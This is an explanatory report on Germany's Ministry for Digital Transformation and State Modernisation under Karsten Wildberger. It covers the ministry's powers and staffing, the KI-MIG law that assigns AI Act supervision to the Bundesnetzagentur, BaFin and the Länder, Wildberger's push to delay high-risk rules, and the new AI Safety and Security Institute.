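# Germany's Ministry for Digital Transformation and State Modernisation under Karsten Wildberger

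## Who runs the ministry, and what can it decide?

The Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, BMDS) is responsible for Germany's digital policy, the federal government's computer systems, telecoms networks and reducing bureaucracy. Chancellor Friedrich Merz created it on 6 May 2025, the day he took office leading a coalition of the centre-right CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD). Karsten Wildberger, a former company executive, has led it since then. The BMDS is also Germany's lead ministry for the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. It drafted the KI-MIG, the German law that names the authorities for applying the Act, which has been in force since 29 July 2026.

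### Why the coalition wanted a digital ministry

Until 2025, several ministries shared digital policy, including transport, economics and interior. *Nieuw ministerie moet digitalisering aanpakken* (Van den Berg, 2025) gives examples of what Germans complained about. Christina Lang, who heads a company that carries out digital projects for the government, said that signing in to a public website could take 14 clicks, compared with two for a bank. When a taxpayer moved between two of the 16 Länder (federal states), the old tax office posted the file and an official at the new one typed it in by hand, which took 20 working hours on average.

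During the coalition talks, two former ministers, a former judge and a media expert proposed a ministry for digital affairs as part of a reform initiative, for which they had consulted about fifty specialists. The coalition parties included such a ministry in their agreement. According to heise's *Government formation*, the agreement's goals for the ministry included a mandatory online account for every citizen, "digital only" access to public offices, the completion of a long-running overhaul of public registers and a new division of tasks between the federation and the Länder.

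A chancellor can redistribute responsibilities by order, without an act of parliament, and Merz created the ministry this way with immediate effect (*Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). Posts and money moved to the ministry with the tasks, along with an extra 10 percent of staff for overheads such as personnel and accounts.

Wildberger told the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 7 May 2026 that the ministry had grown in a year from seven people and an empty office to 550 staff from six ministries (*Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). Merz's order lists five ministries and the Chancellery, so Wildberger presumably counted the Chancellery as the sixth. The growth came mostly from transferring existing officials, and it happened quickly, since van den Berg already put the staff at about five hundred in July 2025. Filling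 the remaining posts has been slower. The ministry told the Green group in the Bundestag that it had 109 vacancies on 30 April 2026, a figure reported by the news site T-Online and in osna.fm's *Over 100 Vacancies Plague newly Established Digital Ministry* (2026). If all 550 staff hold regular posts, about one post in six was empty.

### The minister and his deputies

Wildberger was born in Gießen in 1969 and studied physics in Munich and Aachen, where he took his doctorate in 1997 jointly with the Jülich Research Centre. His official CV, the Bundesregierung's *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, lists an unbroken business career after that. He was a consultant at the Boston Consulting Group from 1998, a manager at Deutsche Telekom from 2003 and a board member at Vodafone in Romania and Britain from 2006. After a year back at Boston Consulting, he joined the boards of the Australian telecoms company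 Telstra in 2012 and the energy group E.ON in 2016. From 2021 he ran Ceconomy, the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. He joined the CDU only in May 2025, the month he became a minister.

The coalition had wanted someone with practical experience of digital projects, and the experts van den Berg cites saw Wildberger's experience as an advantage. They thought a manager would bring a fresh view and expect investments to pay off. Markus Beckedahl, a journalist and digital rights activist, called the choice a "black box", saying that Wildberger had run digital transformations in companies but it was an open question whether he would thrive in politics. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, was more concerned about the ministry's powers than about Wildberger. In its statement on the appointment, it asked for those powers and the ministry's resources to be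 settled quickly and bindingly, and argued that the ministry could act effectively only if it led on the core digital subjects.

A German minister has two kinds of deputy. Parliamentary state secretaries are politicians with a seat in the Bundestag, while the other state secretaries are senior officials. The organisation chart that the BMDS drew up in August 2025 had two of each, and gave departments only to the politicians:

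- Thomas Jarzombek, a CDU politician from Düsseldorf who had long worked on digital and research policy, had three: digital policy and the digital economy, digital infrastructure, and the Deutschland-Stack, a common technical base for public services.
- Philipp Amthor, a CDU home affairs specialist from Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, had internal services and the department for state modernisation and cutting bureaucracy.
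- Markus Richter, an official, came from the interior ministry, where he had been state secretary and the federal government's chief information officer since 2020. KOINNO's *Bundesebene*, a guide to public procurement, still has him as federal chief information officer.
- Luise Hölscher, also an official, had been a state secretary at the finance ministry.

Two of the four, Hölscher and Amthor, have since left. Hölscher is missing from the chart that the BMDS (2026) issued on 1 May 2026, which lists all five departments under Richter. Amthor left in July 2026, when Merz reshuffled his government after the departure of Jens Spahn, the leader of the CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag. Krüger (2026) reports in *Chaos bei Regierungsumbau* that Amthor became coordinator between the federation and the Länder in the Chancellery, and that Gitta Connemann moved from the economics ministry to replace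 him. Connemann, who leads the CDU's business wing, also kept her post as the government's commissioner for small and medium-sized firms, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Connemann bleibt nach Wechsel Mittelstandsbeauftragte* (2026). AI policy belongs to the department for digital policy and the digital economy, which both charts list under Jarzombek.

### What Merz moved to the ministry

The order took responsibilities from six places, often with a carve-out.

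| Previous holder | Moved to the BMDS | Left out of the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellery | Basic questions of digital policy, strategic foresight, behavioural science | None named |
| Interior | Digital administration and its law, control of federal IT, general IT purchasing, federal networks, cybersecurity within the federal administration | Passports, identity cards and identity management; statistics; the security agencies' special network requirements |
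| Transport | Digital and data policy, digital infrastructure | None named |
| Economics | Cutting bureaucracy, digital policy, law on the use of data, digital economy, digital sovereignty, investment reviews | Post |
| Finance | The federal IT service centre (ITZBund), the sovereign cloud | IT for the tax administration, which goes to a new provider under the finance ministry |
| Justice | Lead on applying the AI Act in Germany; the secretariat for better lawmaking and the National Regulatory Control Council, which checks the costs of new laws | None named |

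A general clause near the end of the order says that every transfer includes the European and international side of the subject unless the order provides otherwise. The ministry that applies the AI Act in Germany therefore also leads for the German government when the EU negotiates over it. The BMDS's May 2026 chart shows one unit for AI policy, in the department for digital policy and the digital economy, and a separate unit under a "Chief AI Officer" for the federal administration's own AI, in the Deutschland-Stack department.

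Merz also gave the ministry something close to a veto over other ministries' IT spending. All "essential" IT expenditure of the direct federal administration needs its approval. The exceptions are large: the whole defence ministry and the bodies under it, police and security work under the interior ministry, the foreign intelligence service and the tax administration. The order does not define "essential" and leaves the details to an agreement between the ministries. The BMDS can stop another ministry from buying a system, but the order does not give it the power to make that ministry buy a different one.

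The ministry received its tasks before its budget, and in July 2025 Wildberger told the Bundestag that it still had no budget of its own (Wildberger 2025, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*). He was negotiating the details of the order with the Chancellery and five ministries, and could put together section 24 of the federal budget, which is reserved for the BMDS, only after those talks. He was counting on the special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which is borrowed money outside the regular budget, to finance networks, registers, federal IT and digital identity.

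### What stays with others

The research ministry holds much of the money for developing AI. The same order gave it the development of digital technologies, the government's High-Tech Agenda, the innovation agency SPRIND and the "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. In his July 2025 speech Wildberger promised to support gigafactories "with full force", but the research minister was responsible for them. The economics ministry also kept a role in technology. In her report on the July 2026 reshuffle, Krüger mentions future technologies among its fields.

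The division of responsibilities between the BMDS and the interior ministry is awkward. GUTcert's *Neues Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Staatsmodernisierung (BMDS)* points out that the BMDS is responsible for cybersecurity in the federal administration, while the agency with the expertise, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), still reports to the interior minister. The BMDS works around this by listing the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, on its chart as the federal government's chief information security officer. Responsibility for digital identity is also split, with the BMDS building the smartphone wallet for official documents and the interior ministry keeping identity cards and identity management.

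The Länder constrain the ministry more, because they run most of Germany's public administration and the BMDS has no approval right over their spending. Wildberger called digital administration a "patchwork" in a July 2025 podcast (Bitkom, 2025). He planned to agree with the Länder on spreading digital services that already worked somewhere, and to examine which services the federation could take over centrally. The first part of the plan depends on the consent of the Länder. It has produced a joint modernisation agenda, with commitments that the federation and the Länder must each carry out in their own offices.

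### How the AI Act divides the work

On AI, the remaining limit on the ministry is the European Commission, because of how the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is structured. The Act sorts AI systems by their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified disadvantages. It classes two kinds of system as high-risk: safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, and systems for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms before they sell it. A third group has only transparency duties. Chatbot providers, for example, must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Most other software that uses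 AI faces few or no specific duties under the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a later EU package, postponed some of the high-risk rules.

Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test for and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission supervises these providers through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. If a German company builds a tool for sifting job applications on an American firm's language model, a German authority checks the tool and the Commission deals with the American firm about the model. Where one company makes both the model and the system, the Commission can supervise the system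 too. The BMDS could therefore draft the law that assigns supervisory work within Germany, but neither it nor any other German body can give orders to the maker of a chatbot's underlying model.

### The first-year balance

In his speech of 7 May 2026, Wildberger gave a confident account of administrative reform, though he conceded that change was "tough" going. He said AI now helps to check permit applications and cuts the effort for complex infrastructure permits by more than 80 percent. He also said that the federation and the Länder had agreed on measures including a 30 percent cut in reporting duties, that the cabinet had approved a bill the day before to let authorities try out new procedures, and that the digital vehicle registration document had reached 1.5 million downloads in six months. The downloads are a result and the 30 percent cut is a commitment, but he gave no baseline or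 number of permits for the 80 percent figure.

Others were less impressed. In a formal question that the government answered on 6 May 2026, members of parliament wrote that the ministry had not yet become the strategic driver they wanted (Bundestag, 2026). Maier wrote in *Digitalisierung in Deutschland* in June 2026 that state modernisation was dragging on, and reported the Left party's criticism that the reforms cut into workers' rights. Even Bitkom, which had welcomed the ministry, called for more speed shortly before Wildberger presented a report on state modernisation in 2026 (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Digitalisierung*). A commentary in the same newspaper, *Karsten Wildberger*, granted that he had achieved a fair amount but concluded that people could still overlook the modernisation after more than a year.

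## Who supervises AI in Germany under the law the ministry drafted?

The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms, energy and other networks, supervises AI systems in Germany unless the KI-MIG gives the task to another body. As the country's main market surveillance authority for the AI Act, it checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the Act, and it can act against breaches. But the exceptions are broad. Product safety authorities, the financial supervisor BaFin and the Länder supervise AI in their own fields, and an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur handles AI in federal policing, migration and justice.

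### Almost a year late

The AI Act gave every member state until 2 August 2025 to set penalties and name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which authorises the organisations that test and certify AI systems. Germany missed the deadline. An early election in February 2025 and the coalition talks had taken up the spring, and the BMDS was less than three months old by then.

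The change of government does not explain the next six months of delay. The cabinet did not approve the ministry's bill until 11 February 2026, and Merz sent it to the Bundestag on 9 March, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The digital committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), records the Greens' complaint that in October 2025 they had already called on the government to act.

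The Bundestag first debated the bill on 20 March, and the committee heard ten experts three days later. On 10 June the committee backed an amended version. The CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it, the far-right AfD and the Greens voted against, and the Left abstained. The Bundestag passed it the next day. The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder governments, did not block it when it considered the bill on 10 July. The law came into force on 29 July 2026, four days before the date originally set for most of the AI Act to apply.

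### The default rule and its exceptions

Section 2 of the KI-MIG divides up the supervision of AI. The table is based on the version in the federal law gazette, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026).

| AI system | Supervisor | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the other clauses do not cover, including recruitment, education and critical infrastructure | Bundesnetzagentur | 2(1) |
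| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The authority that already supervises the product | 2(2) |
| AI directly connected with the regulated business of banks, insurers and other listed financial firms | BaFin | 2(3) |
| High-risk AI in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes, outside the Länder's own bodies | Independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | 2(5) |
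| AI that public bodies of the Länder, including municipalities, supply or use | An authority that each Land names | 2(6) |
| AI in the federal tax administration | Bundesnetzagentur, but only with the finance ministry's agreement to enforcement | 2(7) |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | Authorities under Land law | 2(8) |

All these authorities have the same basic powers. They can inspect a system remotely, for example through its programming interface, and bring in outside technicians to help. They can also enter business premises, normally only during working hours.

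### Four cases

If a private company uses software to screen CVs, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible under section 2(1), because recruitment is a high-risk use and no special clause covers an ordinary employer. The same should apply if the employer is a bank, because BaFin supervises only AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity, and hiring staff is not one. If a city council used the same tool, section 2(6) would make the Land's authority responsible.

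BaFin supervises a bank's credit-scoring model under section 2(3). In the Bundestag bill, the government cited credit scoring as a typical case of AI tied to regulated finance, along with risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. BaFin is responsible even for large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, because the AI Act gives the ECB no market surveillance role.

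Under section 2(5), number 1, the independent chamber supervises high-risk biometric systems for law enforcement, including face recognition used by the federal police.

If a Land's police use the same face recognition, the Land's own authority supervises it. Section 2(5) applies only "subject to paragraph 6", and section 2(6) makes the Land's authority responsible for AI that the Land's public bodies use. The government argues that the Länder are states in their own right under the constitution, so a federal authority may not supervise their public bodies. The Land must still make its supervisor as independent as the AI Act requires the chamber to be.

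If every Land named its own authority, 17 bodies could assess police use of the same face-recognition product, and they could disagree. The Länder can reduce that number by delegating their supervisory powers to the Bundesnetzagentur, as the agency pointed out in its statement on the new law (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

### The chamber for policing, migration and justice

The AI Act requires especially independent supervision in these fields. A member state can assign this supervision to its data protection authorities or to another body that meets the same independence conditions. Germany chose the second option and set up the KI-Marktüberwachungskammer (AI market surveillance chamber).

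The chamber has three members: the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, currently Klaus Müller, who chairs it, and the agency's two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority. Under section 4 of the KI-MIG, they may neither seek nor accept instructions from anyone, and agency staff answer only to them while working for the chamber. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year. Its first report is due by 31 March 2027 and will cover only about five months of 2026.

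The government explained in the bill that the chamber would check whether the police had documented their use of remote face recognition in a particular investigation. It would not review whether that use was lawful, because the courts can already do so. The chamber also cannot fine a police force, since section 17 rules out fines against public bodies.

The police have another protection. Before a market surveillance authority acts against any public body, it must tell the office that oversees that body and give it time to comment. It can skip this step in an emergency, unless the body is a law enforcement authority.

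### How a tax case can pass to the finance ministry

Suppose the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI system breaks the AI Act. Section 2(7) then works as follows:

1. The Bundesnetzagentur can investigate the facts on its own authority.
2. Before it uses its enforcement powers, it needs the agreement of the finance ministry, which oversees the tax authority.
3. It can set the ministry a reasonable deadline for an answer.
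4. If they have not agreed by then, responsibility for the case passes to the finance ministry.

The ministry can thus take over a case by withholding its agreement. The government justified the rule by citing the federal tax administration's special constitutional position, and said the transfer prevents a breach from continuing while two authorities argue. It added that EU law obliges the ministry to act independently and impartially once it takes over. That is a lot to expect of a ministry judging an authority it directs. The procedure does not cover local and Land tax offices, because the Länder supervise their own bodies.

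### Coordination, complaints and testing

The KI-MIG gives the Bundesnetzagentur the job of coordinating the authorities that supervise AI. The agency's coordination and competence centre advises the other authorities on difficult cases and works towards a common interpretation of the AI Act, but it cannot give them instructions. If BaFin and a Land authority interpret the same rule differently, the centre can arrange talks between them and publish a recommendation, which neither has to follow.

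Anyone who suspects a breach can write to the complaints office at the Bundesnetzagentur. If another authority is responsible, the office forwards the complaint and tells the sender where it went. An applicant rejected by a screening tool, for example, does not need to work out which authority is responsible under section 2. Germany's whistleblower law also protects employees who report breaches.

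The agency must also run at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test new AI systems under supervision before selling them. Small firms and start-ups have priority under the AI Act, and the KI-MIG extends this priority to research institutes, universities and their spin-offs if their work is close to practical use. The government based its cost estimate on a sandbox that offers regulatory guidance but no computing power or data. Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside the sandbox if the responsible authority approves their plan, and they may treat the plan as approved if they get no reply within 30 days.

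### Fines

The AI Act sets the largest fines, which reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. The KI-MIG sets the procedure for imposing them and makes each German market surveillance authority responsible for fines in its own field. Once an authority has issued a fine, prosecutors can drop the case only with its consent.

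The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for breaches that the EU AI Act does not list as subject to fines. One such breach is refusing to explain an AI-assisted decision to a person affected by it, in the cases where the Act gives them a right to an explanation. A private employer that uses a high-risk screening tool could therefore be fined for refusing a rejected applicant the required explanation, but public employers are exempt from the fines.

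### What the BMDS keeps

The ministry does not supervise any AI systems itself. The KI-MIG explicitly gives it two roles. It reports to the European Commission on whether the German authorities have enough money and staff, and it can issue detailed rules for the Bundesnetzagentur's sandbox without the Bundesrat's consent, or let the agency write them.

The ministry has more influence over the agency than those clauses suggest. The Bundestag bill describes the Bundesnetzagentur's AI work as subject to the BMDS's *Fachaufsicht*, a form of oversight that covers the substance of decisions as well as their legality, and the extra money is to come from the ministry's section of the budget. This oversight does not extend to the chamber. The AI Act also requires market surveillance authorities to work independently and impartially, which limits how far the ministry could properly intervene in an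 individual case.

### One authority or many?

Wildberger argues that Germany does not need a new super-authority and that the constitution limits how far the federation can centralise supervision. In his view, companies are better off with the authorities they already know. A maker of medical devices would otherwise have one authority checking the device and another checking its software.

The constitutional argument is strong for the Länder's own police forces and offices but weaker for everything else. The government considered a single authority for all AI systems, if necessary through a treaty with the Länder, and said it rejected the idea mainly for lack of time. It wrote that such a process could not be finished before the deadline for applying the Act, but that deadline had passed seven months before the bill reached the Bundestag. Lack of time was a reason to start with the existing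 authorities in 2026, but it has little bearing on whether Germany should keep the division permanently.

The government argued that using the data protection authorities for policing and migration would split supervision, blurring responsibilities, producing conflicting interpretations and making authorities compete for scarce AI specialists. But its own design also divides supervision, among the Bundesnetzagentur, BaFin, the product authorities and 16 Länder, so all three problems can arise there too. The government conceded the point about specialists and offered the coordination centre as the remedy. It also argued that data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and lack experience with product regulation. This objection does apply to them in particular, though critics could reply that fundamental rights are the main concern when the police use face recognition.

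The National Regulatory Control Council found the ministry's reasoning understandable but recommended a general review of how Germany organises market surveillance and data protection, to counter fragmentation and duplication. It also wanted companies to have a single contact. According to the Bundestag committee report, the AfD counted six federal authorities and 16 in the Länder and called the result a bureaucratic monster. It said the Bundesrat had raised the same concern about duplication. The CDU/CSU answered that the law pooled expertise and used existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy.

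**Independence.** The Left argued that the chamber probably fails the AI Act's test because its members also run the Bundesnetzagentur. The Greens wanted to move it into a separate independent office, like the one that supervises online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The government had considered making the whole agency or one of its departments independent, but settled on a model close to the agency's existing ruling chambers. It maintained that sharing an organisation does no harm as long as nobody can instruct or oversee the chamber. The KI-MIG rules out instructions, but the Left's objection remains because the same three people answer to ministries in their main job and must ignore them in the chamber. Only a court could settle whether that is independent enough.

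The government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur needs 43 additional posts for its AI work, including about ten for overheads such as personnel and purchasing, at a total cost of about €13.5 million a year until 2028. The cybersecurity agency BSI needs another 13. Across all authorities, the estimate is €49 million a year, of which the Länder and municipalities pay two thirds. The AfD thought this was too much and criticised the federation for refusing to compensate the Länder, while the Greens and the Left feared it was too little. The estimate may not yet be a sound basis for either criticism, since the government itself called it highly uncertain and several authorities had no comparable work on which to base one.

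The experts at the March hearing included representatives of Bitkom and the German AI Association for industry, the consumer federation and AlgorithmWatch for civil society, and the federal data protection commissioner. The Greens said afterwards that the coalition had taken up too few of their suggestions.

### What parliament changed

The coalition's amendments left the division of responsibilities almost intact and tried to make it work better:

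- The government must review the structure within 18 months, by late January 2028, and again within three years. The bill had only mentioned a three-year review in its explanatory notes.
- The coordination centre can offer training and recommendations on its own initiative. It also gets a joint committee of federal and Länder authorities to discuss actual cases, an idea that the SPD traced to a trial run of the law with authorities and companies.
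- The Bundesnetzagentur must publish a list of who is responsible for what, and make its complaints system accessible and easy to use.
- It keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water supply.
- It supervises AI used by insurance brokers, investment advisers and similar intermediaries, which the bill might have left to various financial supervisors.

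The finance ministry's say over enforcement also grew. It now extends to the pension institution for public employees, the VBL.

In an accompanying resolution, the Bundestag asked the government to have the Bundesnetzagentur's advice to companies and authorities reviewed regularly, using performance figures that the agency is to develop. It also said Germany should keep pursuing a "one-stop shop" within the federal system, implicitly admitting that the KI-MIG has not created one. The digital committee promised to discuss the law twice a year with people from public administration, business, civil society and research.

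The Greens had put forward a motion with 21 demands, including an independent advisory council with its own office and budget, deadlines for handling complaints, binding guidance from the data protection authorities and a public register of AI in the federal administration. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted the motion down.

### The first months of supervision

The Bundesnetzagentur took up its new role on 29 July 2026 and emphasised advice. Müller called it an "enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem" and promised to protect security and basic rights. Its AI Service Desk was already running, with an online tool that gives companies a first estimate of how the AI Act classifies their system. The sandbox was still being set up.

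The Digital Omnibus has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so a CV-screening tool or a credit-scoring model does not yet have to meet most of the requirements that the German authorities will check. For now, the enforceable rules are mainly the bans, which have applied since February 2025, and the transparency duties. The chamber's report in March 2027 will be the first that the KI-MIG requires, and it will cover only policing, migration, justice and democratic processes. The law requires no report to the Bundestag on the rest of the system until the government's first review, due by January 2028.

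## What does Wildberger want AI regulation to do?

Wildberger wants the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to apply later and to hinder companies less, but he defends having a common European law on AI. He argues that Germany can influence the technology only if it builds AI itself, and that regulating too much in advance would leave that work to others. In July 2026 the EU adopted a postponement at least as long as the one Germany had requested. Wildberger has said far less about the risks of the most capable models than about growth, though the government has set up an institute to study them.

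### The call for a delay

Early on, Wildberger called for a one-year delay to the AI Act's rules for both groups of high-risk systems, the products listed in Annex I and the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Several months later, the German government included this delay in a list of changes it wanted to the EU's digital laws, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. The longest part of the list concerned AI. The requests went well beyond the small amendments usual in such procedures, and the government had negotiated over them internally for weeks.

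At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, Wildberger and his French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, both backed a delay (Euronews, 2025). Le Hénanff said that the Act's uncertainties were slowing innovation while the United States and China led the race. A practical reason for the uncertainty was the lack of harmonised standards, the agreed technical specifications that companies can most easily use to show that they comply. In May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) was still advising manufacturers on what to do until such standards appeared.

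### The speech of 20 March 2026

Introducing the KI-MIG in the Bundestag, Wildberger opened his speech *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026) with the story of a young founder from Munich whose AI makes production processes up to 20 percent more efficient. Her first customer was a US company. He said the legal framework there was quicker and implementation simpler, though the product worked no better.

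The story is weak evidence against the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and software that makes production more efficient is high-risk only if it is a safety component or has one of the uses the Act lists. Customers may have worried about future rules or about other laws, such as data protection, but Wildberger did not say which law was the obstacle.

Wildberger's main argument was that if Germany regulated away every risk from the outset, others would set the standards, and Germany would lose the chance to bring in its own values and sell its own products. He said that AI reasons, plans and acts, and that the values people build into it determine whose interests it serves. His argument assumes that rules are a large part of what holds German companies back, but money may matter more. Leisegang (2026) notes in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* that the government spends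 only a fraction of what American companies invest in AI.

Wildberger also defended regulation, saying that well-made EU rules could be an advantage for Germany as a business location. He called for "smart regulation" that makes innovation possible, and said the government was pressing for improvements in the Digital Omnibus but did not name any. Later he warned that children who leave their thinking to chatbots lose creativity, resilience and moral judgement. He concluded that safety is "not a brake" but "our moat".

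Wildberger expected trustworthiness to become a moat, an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, in health care, public administration and industry, and thought Germany could lead the way. The idea is plausible for a hospital that cannot test a diagnostic system itself and needs some proof that it is safe. But American suppliers must meet the same EU requirements as German ones, so the law helps German companies only if they meet it better or sooner. Postponing the requirements also delays the proof of safety that the hospital needs. Wildberger gave only a general direction in the speech, without saying which risks he would regulate in advance and which he would leave until harm occurred.

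### Speeches and articles written with AI

In June 2026 the weekly newspaper Die Zeit reported that AI had apparently written large parts of several speeches and guest articles by Wildberger. It had checked them with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. According to Kurier's *Deutscher Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Reden und Gastbeiträge von KI schreiben* (2026), Pangram attributed to AI almost all of an April 2026 article in the business daily Handelsblatt, most of a March article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung, and all of a speech at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Kurier dates the speech to July 2024, ten months before Wildberger became a minister, so the year may be wrong.

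According to a Bundestag paper on the affair, the speeches in which AI had probably written at least whole passages included four to parliament. Pangram cannot prove this, but the ministry confirmed that Wildberger had used AI for those texts. A spokesman called AI a working tool and said that a human always had to check, change and decide. The ministry had not told the newspapers about his use of AI.

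Kurier does not identify the Bundestag speeches, so the speech of 20 March may be one of them. Either way, it is good evidence of government policy, because Wildberger delivered it in parliament and is responsible for what he said. It is weaker evidence of his own views, and a single striking phrase such as the "moat" should not carry much weight. The same is true of ministers' speeches drafted by human speechwriters. Interviews probably reflect his views more closely, though he qualified one within hours in October 2026.

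### What Germany asked for and what the EU adopted

The EU adopted its changes to the AI Act on 8 July 2026, less than a month before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Politikexpress' *KI-Verordnung* (2026) sets out the new dates.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
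| Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes fake nude images of people or depictions of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

Germany had asked for a twelve-month delay in both high-risk categories. It got twelve months for products and sixteen for the sensitive uses. France had also wanted a delay, so the outcome is not Germany's achievement alone.

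The EU changed the substance of the rules for industrial AI as well as the date. Previously, a machine that used AI for a safety function could fall under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. Taylor Wessing explains that manufacturers no longer have to apply both sets of rules at once, but the level of protection for health and safety must stay equivalent. Until specific AI standards exist under the machinery law, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. If no harmonised standards exist, they must assess the risks using current technical standards and, to avoid liability, the state of science and technology.

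Other parts of the Act took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, including the transparency duty for chatbots and the Commission's full powers against providers of general-purpose AI models.

Leisegang reports that the German government also wants to loosen the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to let AI companies train language models on personal data. He objects that this would weaken people's rights and mainly benefit the dominant US and Chinese companies. If he is right about who benefits, the change would work against Wildberger's aim of building more AI in Germany, although German start-ups also need training data and could benefit too.

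### Cyberattacks, children and the most capable models

The government's clearest step on the most capable models is the German AI Safety and Security Institute. The National Security Council, a body of senior ministers under the chancellor, decided to create it on 8 June 2026. Its tasks include assessing AI risks and examining the laws for crises, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, traces the wider public interest to a debate over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, against Germany's financial system.

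Wildberger supports the national AI safety institute. The day after the decision to set it up, he said it should follow the British model and bring together top experts, as dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reported. At its launch, he said Germany needed an institute that could move as fast as the technology. According to invest-in.berlin, its work covers cyber risks and, increasingly, concerns about people losing control of powerful systems. But it was the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, who stressed that AI must remain controllable.

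Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute advises the government and tests models, but it does not enforce the AI Act and has no power to stop a model. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes its start as a "virtual" body in Berlin. The BSI handles security, and the Bundesnetzagentur handles safety. The BMDS formally announced the institute on 31 August 2026, more than two years after Germany endorsed an international statement in Seoul in favour of such institutes.

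The institute's remit is still unsettled. The National Security Council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity. Jarzombek, Wildberger's parliamentary state secretary, has indicated that the institute will grow and cover more subjects, and the ministry has confirmed this for a second phase. The ministry also wants the institute to evaluate the opportunities that advanced AI offers Germany. Several outside proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as loss of control.

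Pralle and colleagues see a problem in the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur. If an AI company voluntarily let the institute test an unreleased model and the test revealed a weakness, the Bundesnetzagentur could use the result to ask the Commission to act against the company. Companies that foresee this may refuse access, and the institute would then not see the models it most needs to test. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share general findings with the two agencies, but no details about individual developers.

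Pay is another obstacle to Wildberger's plan to hire world-class experts. Federally funded bodies generally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues propose a state-owned company, like the innovation agency SPRIND, with a legal exemption from this rule. Proposals for the institute's budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. In July 2026 the government said it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure.

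Wildberger's remarks about the institute are mostly about expertise and speed. In them, he does not say what Germany should do if it found a model too dangerous, or whether he would support limits on developing such models. He has been more specific about cyberattacks. In an interview with the news agency dpa on 1 December 2026, which appeared in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*, he said that AI and autonomous systems were changing the reach and speed of attacks. He cited the manipulation of networked supermarket refrigeration systems as a reason to close known security gaps, and said that every citizen and company was responsible for their own equipment. The newspaper also reports that he considers age checks for AI conceivable.

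### Jobs, growth and an AI tax

In his March speech Wildberger said that AI would change the labour market and that its productivity gains had to reach people. "Machines don't consume," he told the Bundestag, adding that they do not buy food or go on holiday. He suggested a way to share the gains in an interview that the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel published on 13 October 2026. He said that Germany had to tax the "extremely high revenue" from AI and could use the money to finance the transition. dpa-AFX's *Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026) reported the proposal that day. The money would pay for retraining and new jobs, for example in skilled trades and care.

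He backed away within hours. *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes." He did not rule out a later tax. *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him telling an employers' conference that Germany had enough taxes and that the debate had oversimplified his remark. He named no rate, tax base or timetable. But he had originally said "we must tax" this revenue and called it his own approach.

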